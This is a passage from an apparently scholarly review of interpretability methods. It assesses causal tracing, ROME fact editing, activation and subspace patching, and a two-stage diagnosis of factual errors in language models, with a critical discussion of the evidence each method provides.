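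Both groups propose reporting norms. Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist on which researchers state the exact quantity they measured, the rung of their evidence and of their claim, the alternatives they have not ruled out, the variations they tried, and the cases to which the result applies. Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and what strategy supports it. Researchers would also list their assumptions in a numbered section, with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refuting result for each, and discuss how their conclusions change if an assumption fails.

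Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. Lan and colleagues would add a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms after publication, and where guidelines can change as researchers learn more. A useful entry for the "Sydney" diagnosis would be quite short. It might list the causal claim's assumption that the late heads receive "Canberra" and fail to copy it, the resulting prediction that restoring the subject's vector alone will leave the error in place, and the conclusion that the error arises in the earlier layers if this restores "Canberra" instead.

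## Locating and editing stored facts in GPT models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) is the best-known attempt to find where a language model stores a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues studied how GPT models correctly complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They didn't explain errors, but their study set a pattern of finding the component that seems to hold a fact, editing it, and offering the success of the edit as confirmation. Researchers soon repeated this pattern elsewhere, for example on a non-transformer model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Anyone who repairs a recall failure at a suspected component and counts the repair as evidence is reasoning the same way.

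### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence about the Space Needle, and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which building the sentence mentions and will probably answer wrongly. In the third run they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. The indirect effect of that activation is

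$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

In one GPT-J example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a single activation raised it to 0.301 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.30.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Late layers also had a strong effect at the last word of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the answer from that position.

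In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. This removed the effect of restoring vectors from the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect for higher layers. The early vectors therefore seem to depend on the middle MLPs to produce the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output its memorized properties, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

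### Rewriting one fact with ROME

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests this account with rank-one model editing (ROME), a method for changing a single fact in a single MLP. ROME treats the MLP's down-projection matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a pattern of neuron activity, the key $k$, to an output vector, the value $v$.

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first computes the subject's key $k_*$, which is the neuron activity at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. It then searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix to

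$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edited MLP now outputs the vector for Paris in response to "Space Needle". The matrix $C$ summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and is used to keep the disturbance to other memories small. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is one column multiplied by one row.

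This procedure does not require $W$ to have held the old fact. The formula uses the layer's current output, $Wk_*$, whatever its value, and the search for $v_*$ optimizes only for the new answer.

To evaluate the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and questions about similar subjects whose answers an edit should not change. The results below are for 7,500 of the statements in GPT-2 XL.

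| Editing method | New answer more probable than old | Same, on rewordings | Old answer still more probable for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning damaged answers about similar subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed on rewordings. ROME did well on both. After an edit that gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, the model also credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

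Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they generalized best to reworded prompts around layer 18, close to the tracing peak. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The match was between two averages, which could both peak in the middle layers for unrelated reasons. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison separately for each fact. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there than a fact with a weak one.

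They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in this model. For each fact, the researchers took the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring five adjacent MLPs at a time, and expressed it as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer and computed a rewrite score:

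$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

A score of 1 means that the edited model gives the false answer with certainty.

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to the rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Knowing where tracing had located a fact therefore explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer alone.

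That first comparison has a ceiling problem. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the facts differed little in how well the edits worked, and tracing had little to explain. Hase and colleagues also ran a wider set of experiments with more room for an effect. They set five editing tasks:

- inserting a false answer
- changing the answer to the one the model gave when the subject was noisy
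- erasing the true answer
- strengthening the true answer
- forcing the true answer out of a prompt with a noisy subject, which closely imitates tracing

They combined these with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its change over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2%. The clearest positive relationship appeared when fine-tuning was used for the last task, which was designed to resemble tracing, but even there tracing added only about 3%.

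The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other measures of edit success, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. They tested only short prompts and no model larger than GPT-J, and they note that larger models may behave differently. Their result is also limited to the choice of layer. Tracing had also pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens, but nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts either.

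### Why an edit can work where tracing finds little

Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so one layer can outweigh the others. Suppose that layers 14 to 18 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that eventually adds 9 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer while leaving the stored fact in place. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which many layers could store a given fact and some happen to. But they note that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, so the layer at which information enters the stream should matter. They leave the question open.

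If the original conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact is right, edits should succeed at many layers, so success at one layer is weak evidence of which layer holds the fact now.

Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing is used to find which activations carry information about the fact during a run, while editing is used to find where a change in the weights would best change the answer. On this view, their results do not refute the tracing maps, and GPT-J may well carry information about some facts at layers 16 to 20 even though an edit at layer 6 can override it. But if the two methods answer different questions, a successful edit adds no evidence that tracing found the right place, although editing was supposed to provide that support.

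### An effect through a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offered a more exact explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which arose from a problem with subspace patching. This method replaces a component's activation along only one or a few directions, rather than replacing the whole activation, in the hope of isolating a single feature.

Take the neuron activity of one MLP at the end of two prompts, $x_E$ for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and $x_C$ for "The Colosseum is in". Patching the second into the first along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

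$$x_E' = x_E + (v^\top x_C - v^\top x_E)\,v$$

Now let $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. The prompts differ by an amount $\delta$ along $u$, but the MLP's output matrix $W$ maps $u$ to zero, so later layers never receive this difference. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. Along $w$ the two prompts have the same value, but a change there would push the answer towards "Rome". They call this direction dormant. In a normal run, neither direction influences the choice between "Paris" and "Rome". The patch, however, adds

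$$\frac{\delta}{2}(u + w)$$

to the activity. The output matrix discards the part along $u$ and passes on the part along $w$, and the answer moves towards "Rome". A researcher who saw only the change in the answer would conclude that the MLP represents the landmark's location along $v$.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output.

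Makelov and colleagues took pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly and used gradient descent to search the MLPs of different layers for a direction along which patching would change the first answer to the second. They found directions with a strong effect, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Patching the MLP's entire activity, which should transfer anything it represented about a fact's subject, such as the Colosseum, barely changed the balance between the two answers.

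A rank-one ROME edit adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how far the neuron activity points in a certain direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention closely related to subspace patching does nearly the same thing. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two were very similar on every measure they used. When they removed the intervention's disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed at these layers by opening a dormant route, whether or not the layer stored the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result. Opening such a route is not a defect, because an edit is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success does not show that the fact was stored there.

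Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. The group includes the developers of the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They applied the same check to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had built to copy its input, using the direction that everyone agreed was correct. Removing that direction's disconnected part destroyed 80% of its effect, so the check would reject a correct explanation. They also noted that the factual recall experiment trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the Colosseum's answer and would probably fail on other landmarks.

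The first objection shows that a direction should not be rejected just because its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. The stronger evidence is that patching the whole MLP did almost nothing, since the same test would have changed the toy network's output completely. Two real signals inside the MLP might still cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found such directions in the "Mary and John" task even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers. The second objection is a good reason not to judge the search method by this experiment, but it barely weakens the warning about edits, because ROME also changes one fact at a time. A diagnosis based on one repaired answer is open to the same criticism.

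### What tracing finds depends on the damage and the measure

If edits can't confirm what tracing finds, the tracing results have to be judged on their own, and they depend partly on the settings. Meng and colleagues had found their results stable under different amounts and kinds of noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made a bigger change by replacing the noise with another subject, so that the corrupted run used "The Colosseum is in". They tested 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five adjacent MLPs at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with a substituted subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

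Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters in normal use. Their evidence comes from the "Mary and John" task, in which certain late attention heads normally place 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Substituting a name kept this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles, whereas with noise the heads placed 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are false, and in some arithmetic tasks substitution gave a sharper peak than noise did.

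The measure also affected which token seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token ranked ahead when the metric was probability and behind when it was the logit difference. The original tracing study, which used noise and probability, reported the special role of that token as one of its main findings.

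Restoring several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did for MLPs, also produces a sharper peak. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring those layers one at a time. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers may work together, but then the effect belongs to the group, and a researcher can't assign the fact to layer 15. Zhang and Nanda recommend substituting a similar subject, scoring by logit difference, and starting with single layers.

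### Later tests of location and repair

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether editing random components would work as well as editing localized ones. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained probes to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads where the probes did best. Steering those heads with a vector computed from average activations improved the answers far more than steering 16 random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), so the selected location passed a matched random control.

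Wang and Veitch then used a training procedure to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all layers, but so did many of the random sets. The researchers also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each sufficient, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. The first control was probably misleading because the selection and the steering vectors used the same activation statistics, so heads that the probes ranked low also received poor vectors. The selected heads kept a small advantage when they were scored on multiple-choice probabilities instead of written answers. The study covers one model, and truthfulness on such questions is broader than recall. Still, it exposes a weakness in random controls, because a poorly optimized edit to random heads can fail for reasons unrelated to location.

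Tracing can also locate the same fact at different layers depending on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring tracing and editing, gives examples. Tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. Two wordings about the Space Needle pointed to layers 18 and 14. These few examples are not a systematic test, but ROME edits one layer, and in these cases the choice of layer would depend on the prompt's wording.

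*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, causal tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating recall, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 for a gradient-based method and 0.95 and 0.98 for removing MLPs. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, that correlation was only 0.33 because edits still worked in later layers, where tracing effects had declined. These correlations are across layers, so even the 0.98 for LLaDA does not show that tracing could pick the best layer to edit for an individual fact.

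Some researchers still find that more precise localization helps. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers, and reports more successful edits, with less damage to unrelated facts, than earlier methods based on causal tracing. Choosing weights more finely may well improve editing, but for the reasons given earlier, this doesn't show that the chosen neurons held the fact. Others skip localization. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, applies ROME at a software package's default layer without any tracing.

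### What a repair has to be compared with

Suppose a researcher traces the "Sydney" error to an MLP at layer 12, edits that MLP, and gets "Canberra". The repair might score very well on CounterFact's measures, working on reworded prompts without harming answers about New Zealand. ROME met similar standards at layers where tracing had found little, so the repair would count in favor of layer 12 only if it worked better there than equally well-optimized repairs at other layers, and if that advantage was largest for the errors that tracing assigns to layer 12. Hase and colleagues made a similar comparison for correctly recalled facts, which can serve as a template for errors.

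Agreement between methods should also be checked fact by fact. Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing agreed when averaged over facts, but Hase and colleagues found no agreement when they looked at individual facts. In Dream, three methods of locating recall agreed almost perfectly but did not predict where edits would work. All three measure what the unedited model uses, whereas an edit can create a route that the model did not use before.

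These experiments also do not establish why a model makes mistakes without being edited, because most of the edits turned right answers into wrong ones. To study those mistakes, researchers had to apply tracing to answers that were wrong from the start.

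## Missing knowledge or failed selection: a two-stage diagnosis

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied wrong answers and proposed that they come from a breakdown at one of two stages in the standard picture of recall. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. In an enrichment failure, the early MLPs do not supply the right answer, "Canberra", at the word "Australia". In an extraction failure, they supply it, but the later attention heads do not select it.

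The two-stage diagnosis roughly separates facts the model lacks from facts it has but cannot retrieve, and links each failure to specific internal components. If the diagnosis is right, a researcher could examine a model's internals after an error and tell which stage to repair.

### Which answers counted as errors

Yu and colleagues took about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts from ParaRel, a dataset with several wordings of each fact. They used only relations with a single right answer, such as a company's headquarters or a person's native language. The three models were similar in size: Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). The researchers treated the most probable capitalised token as the model's answer, and dropped any prompt if the model's 50 most probable tokens included no capitalised word.

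| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment failures among the errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures among the errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Dropping prompts left about 63% of the original 80,000 for Llama-2, 52% for Pythia and 41% for GPT-J, so the percentages describe a different set of questions for each model.

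Some of the errors are also doubtful. The appendix lists six that Yu and colleagues drew at random. In one, the model completed "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", which they counted as an extraction failure because the dataset gives "Germany". Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right, yet the paper's opening figure uses this example to illustrate extraction failures. In another, the model completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of "Ukraine". They counted this as an enrichment failure, but the model may just have continued the sentence with a date. Six examples are too few to estimate how many errors have such problems, but they show that a strange answer does not necessarily mean the model lacked the fact.

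### The top 1% rule

To sort the errors, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer's MLP output at the last token of the subject. They found the rank of the right answer $o$ in each layer and kept the best one:

$$\rho^*(o) = \min_{l}\ \text{rank}\big(o;\, m^{l}\big)$$

An error counted as an extraction failure if the correct answer's best rank across layers was within the top 1% of the vocabulary, and as an enrichment failure otherwise. The cut-off was 320th place for Llama-2 and 502nd for the other two models. If "Canberra" ranked 300th in just one Llama-2 layer, the "Sydney" error would count as an extraction failure.

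The great majority of correctly answered prompts met the threshold, while a sizeable share of the errors did not, which supports the rule. But the threshold is easy to meet, because a word can reach it in any layer. If a word's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in $1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%$ of cases. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, and many of the right answers are common words such as "English", "Spain" and "BBC", which an MLP might promote for almost any subject. A simple control would be to check how often "Vienna" reaches the top 1% at the word "Australia". If it did so as often as "Canberra", the rule would be detecting capital cities in general. Yu and colleagues report no such baseline.

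The rule can also err in the other direction, because the logit lens may miss information that the model has stored. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, especially for early layers, to which they attribute enrichment failures. In Geva and colleagues' study, even the answers GPT-2 went on to give ranked outside the top 1% on average, though the researchers ranked words using the whole subject vector rather than the best MLP output.

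This makes GPT-J's result hard to interpret. GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the same text, the Pile, and had similar accuracy, but GPT-J's share of enrichment failures was more than twice as high. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J lacks more general knowledge. By their rule, GPT-J was missing the right answer on about 49% of all its retained prompts and Pythia on about 23%. To reach similar accuracy, GPT-J would have to be much better at selecting answers that are available. Perhaps it is, or perhaps the logit lens works less well on its MLPs when the signal is weak. Repeating the analysis with a lens fitted separately to each layer, which Yu and colleagues recommend for future work, might settle this.

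The evidence for the second stage is weaker still, because an error counted as an extraction failure if the right answer had passed the first threshold. Yu and colleagues did measure how strongly the attention output at the last token favored the right answer over the 100 words that the MLPs had promoted most. It favored the right answer less in both types of error than in correct runs. They reasonably explain that attention can't select an answer that never arrived. But attention at the last token feeds almost directly into the output, so we should expect a weak signal for the right answer there whenever the model gets the question wrong. The weak signal could come from a fault in the heads, an unusually strong link to "Sydney", or too little information about the word "capital".

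### Two descriptions of the patching experiment

Yu and colleagues tried to confirm the two causes by intervention. For each error, they ran the original prompt and recorded $D$, the log ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers. Next they added random noise to the subject's word vectors, kept only noise that moved the model towards the right answer, and recorded the new ratio $D'$. In a third run they exchanged one activation between the first two runs and recorded $D''$. They did this in every layer, for MLP outputs at the subject's last token and attention outputs at the prompt's last token.

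It is unclear which noise they accepted. According to the main text, the condition was $D' < 1$, and such noise makes the model prefer the right answer. But $D'$ is a logarithm, so the right answer is more probable only when $D' < 0$. At $D' = 0.9$, the wrong answer is still about 2.5 times as probable. This may be a slip, since the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's must be below 1, which is equivalent to $D' < 0$.

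In the appendix, Yu and colleagues used a looser condition, accepting any noise that lowered $D$ at all. About 71% of their samples did, and $D$ fell on average from 11.7 to 2.3. With natural logarithms, an average of 2.3 means the wrong answer was still about ten times as probable as the right one, so the typical "truthful" run would still have ended in an error. An average of 2.3 is also impossible if every accepted value was below 1. The appendix uses the notation of an earlier draft, so it may describe an older version of the experiment. It also sets the standard deviation of the noise to 1, while the main text sets it to three times that of the word vectors, which was about 0.15 in Meng and colleagues' original tracing experiment. This difference could matter because tracing results can depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

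The direction of the patch is also unclear. In the step-by-step description, the researchers kept the noisy prompt and restored one activation from the original, wrong run. In the explanation after it, they replaced an activation in the wrong run with one from the noisy run. Their formula for the effect, $D'' - D$, fits the second version except for its sign, but they define $D''$ according to the first.

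That mixture, taken literally, would reverse the results. Suppose $D$ is 11.7 and $D'$ is 2.3, as in the appendix. Restoring an irrelevant activation in the noisy run would leave $D''$ at 2.3, for an effect of −9.4, while restoring one that fully brought back the error would have an effect of 0, so the irrelevant activation would appear to reduce the error most. The scales on the published maps start at zero and reach at most about 1.5, so the researchers probably used a more sensible calculation, in one direction or the other.

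If patching an activation from a wrong run into a noisy run has a large effect, the activation helps restore the wrong answer. This comes close to a test of sufficiency, but only if the noisy run would otherwise have produced the right answer. With $D'$ at 2.3, the noisy run already favors the wrong answer, and the patch only increases its margin.

If Yu and colleagues instead put noisy activations into wrong runs, a large effect means the wrong answer's lead depends partly on that activation, which is closer to a test of necessity. But the patch would remove the error only if it brought $D''$ below zero. If the appendix's average applies to these maps, an average effect of 1.5 is only about an eighth of the 11.7 lead. They report how far the log ratio moved but not how many answers changed.

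### What noise can reveal about a missing fact

Random noise on the word "Australia" cannot supply the fact that the capital is Canberra, whichever patching direction is used. It can erase the information about which country the prompt names, and with it the model's preference for "Sydney". $D$ then falls even though the model is no closer to recalling the fact. The necessity test requires activations that show what the components would do without the fault, and such a run doesn't provide them. The problem is worst for enrichment failures, because by hypothesis the model has no right answer for the noise to uncover.

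Meng and colleagues had found strong effects in similar places when they traced correct answers, so the maps might show the normal route by which information about the subject reaches the output. An activation on that route will also affect a wrong answer, even if the activation isn't faulty.

But a shared route does not explain why the maps differ between the two types of error. The strongest effects came mostly from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for errors sorted as enrichment failures, and mostly from upper-layer attention just before the answer for those sorted as extraction failures. Yu and colleagues sorted the errors with the logit lens and obtained the maps by patching, so two methods agree to some extent, which is the study's best evidence that the division is real. Even so, the upper heads need not have malfunctioned. If "Australia" is strongly linked to "Sydney", heads that carry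 this link to the end of the prompt will have a large effect on the error while working exactly as they do for correct answers.

In the earlier draft, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues sorted errors by tracing alone, according to whether the effects were stronger in the first half of the layers, at the subject, or in the second half, at the end of the prompt. Of 6,097 errors by Llama-2, 31.9% were early and 68.1% late. The published rule also puts most Llama-2 errors in the later stage, but the researchers don't report how many individual errors the two rules would sort the same way. Similar totals could hide a lot of disagreement, as they did when Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact.

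The draft also attributed the errors to upper-layer MLPs, which had some of the largest effects at the end of the prompt. The published patching experiment did not measure MLPs at that position, so their absence from the final diagnosis is not evidence against their contributing to the errors.

### Differences visible from outside

Yu and colleagues also compared the two groups of errors using measures that do not depend on reading the middle layers. They measured how strongly the subject is associated with each answer, using the inner product of their input vectors, and how often the wrong answer stayed the same when they added noise. They also measured the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain. The figures are averages over the three models.

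| Measure | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that leave the wrong answer ahead | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In both groups, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, and both associations were stronger in extraction failures. This fits the idea that a model often answers with something familiar about a well-known subject. But the evidence is not fully independent, because a word already close to the subject at the input is more likely to rank high in the MLP outputs, and the researchers used that rank to classify the errors.

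The difference under noise is larger. For extraction failures, 55% of noise samples put the right answer ahead of the wrong one, compared with 14% for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction failure the model has already retrieved the right answer and is only "one step away" from choosing it. Another explanation is that noise simply erases the subject. Little would then favor either answer, and the right one might come out ahead about half the time. But a wrong answer such as "April", which comes from the wording of the prompt, would stay ahead because the words "is formed in" are still there. On this view, the errors differ in whether the wrong answer depended on the subject, and the noise results are only weak evidence about whether the model had retrieved the right one. Adding noise to the subject in questions with an arbitrary pair of candidate answers would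 help to separate these explanations.

Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when making enrichment failures, but the published entropy for these failures was lower, meaning the models were more certain. In the draft, Llama-2's entropy was 4.39 for early errors and 4.17 for late ones, which matches the claim. The claim may have been carried over from the draft after the sorting rule and the set of models changed.

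### A repair that supplies the answers

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions they had answered wrongly. Besides the ordinary training loss, which rewards the right answer at the output, they added two terms that act on intermediate layers:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} - \sum_{l} \ln p_{\text{MLP}}^{l}(y) - \sum_{l} \ln \frac{p_{\text{att}}^{l}(y)}{p_{\text{att}}^{l}(y')}$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $y'$ is the model's wrong answer, and each $p^l$ is a probability read from layer $l$ with the logit lens. The first added term trains the MLPs to promote the right answer, and the second trains attention to favor it over the wrong one. The method is called Mechanistic Hallucination Mitigation (MHM).

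The experiments used Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The effectiveness test used GPT-4's rewordings of the training questions, and the specificity test measured how many originally correct answers remained correct.

| Model and method | Natural Questions: reworded errors fixed | Natural Questions: right answers kept | TruthfulQA: reworded errors fixed | TruthfulQA: right answers kept |
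|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 82.3% | 44.1% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2, MHM | 47.6% | 95.5% | 48.2% | 95.6% |
| Pythia, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.9% | 89.9% | 34.7% | 96.7% |
| Pythia, MHM | 46.9% | 92.4% | 45.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.4% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-J, MHM | 43.8% | 89.4% | 49.7% | 95.8% |

MHM fixed more errors than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, by 3.7 to 11.2 percentage points, and kept more right answers in four. The clearest benefit was for Llama-2 on Natural Questions, where ordinary fine-tuning made 17.7% of the right answers wrong and MHM only 4.5%. The added terms seem useful, although the published results have no error bars.

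The gain is much weaker evidence about what caused the errors. Training supplied the answers, and every question in the effectiveness test was a rewording of a training question. A model can learn "Canberra" this way whether it originally lacked the fact or knew it but failed to select it. The test shows that the repair generalizes to new wordings, but it includes no new facts.

Llama-2 could answer more than a quarter of the reworded Natural Questions errors without having been trained on the answers, so the 47.6% should not be read as a gain from zero. With five worked examples in the prompt, it got 27.5% right. With DoLa, a method that changes how the model chooses words by contrasting its early and late layers, it got 27.0% right.

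MHM also used the wrong answer as a target to suppress, which ordinary fine-tuning did not. A fairer comparison would have been fine-tuning with a penalty on "Sydney" at the final output only. If that worked as well as MHM, MHM's advantage would come from knowing which mistake to avoid.

The diagnosis and the repair also focus on different layers. The diagnosis attributes enrichment failures to lower-layer MLPs. In the appendix, Yu and colleagues report applying both loss terms to layers 20 to 25, because their logit lens readings showed the most information about right answers there. These layers lie in the upper half of every model, since Llama-2 and Pythia have 32 layers and GPT-J has 28. Training might still have changed the lower-layer MLPs, because a loss in a later layer can alter the weights of earlier ones, but the researchers did not measure where the weights changed.

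They report no results for layers 5 to 10, for randomly chosen layers, or for either term on its own. They tried several weights for the added terms and found that values from 0.1 to 1.0 generally worked well. They also tested MEND, an editing method, on the last three MLP blocks, where it did worse than MHM in every setting. But MEND modifies weights by a different procedure, so its poorer result is weak evidence about whether layers 20 to 25 were the right layers to target.

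The study also did not show that repairing one stage fixes only its own type of error. Yu and colleagues sorted the ParaRel errors by type but did not report doing so for the errors in the repair experiment. Instead, they suggested that Natural Questions errors often come from missing knowledge and TruthfulQA errors from confusing alternatives, noting that DoLa helped little on Natural Questions and MEND performed poorly on TruthfulQA. This pattern gives their suggestion some support, because DoLa adds no facts. However, models wrote free answers to Natural Questions but were scored on TruthfulQA by the probability of fixed options, so the benchmarks differ in more than the type of error.

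A direct test would apply the top 1% rule to the errors before training, then train one model with only the MLP term and another with only the attention term. The MLP term should fix mainly enrichment failures and the attention term mainly extraction failures. Hu and colleagues summarise work by Gekhman and others (2024) in which models learned new facts more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge, and sometimes made more errors about old facts after learning the new ones. This suggests that if enrichment failures are missing facts, ordinary fine-tuning should correct them more slowly than extraction failures and make more previously correct answers wrong.

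### Later tests of the division

Other researchers soon treated the two types as established. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both among its causes of error, and *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Yu and colleagues with finding internal signatures that predict errors. Their draft mentioned detectors built from the tracing results, but the published version replaced them with the repair and makes no predictions for unseen questions.

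In the closest later test, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues used different models and a different rule. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions built from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they stopped later tokens from attending to the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Their example of an associated error is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the model strongly links Obama with Chicago but applies that link to the wrong relation.

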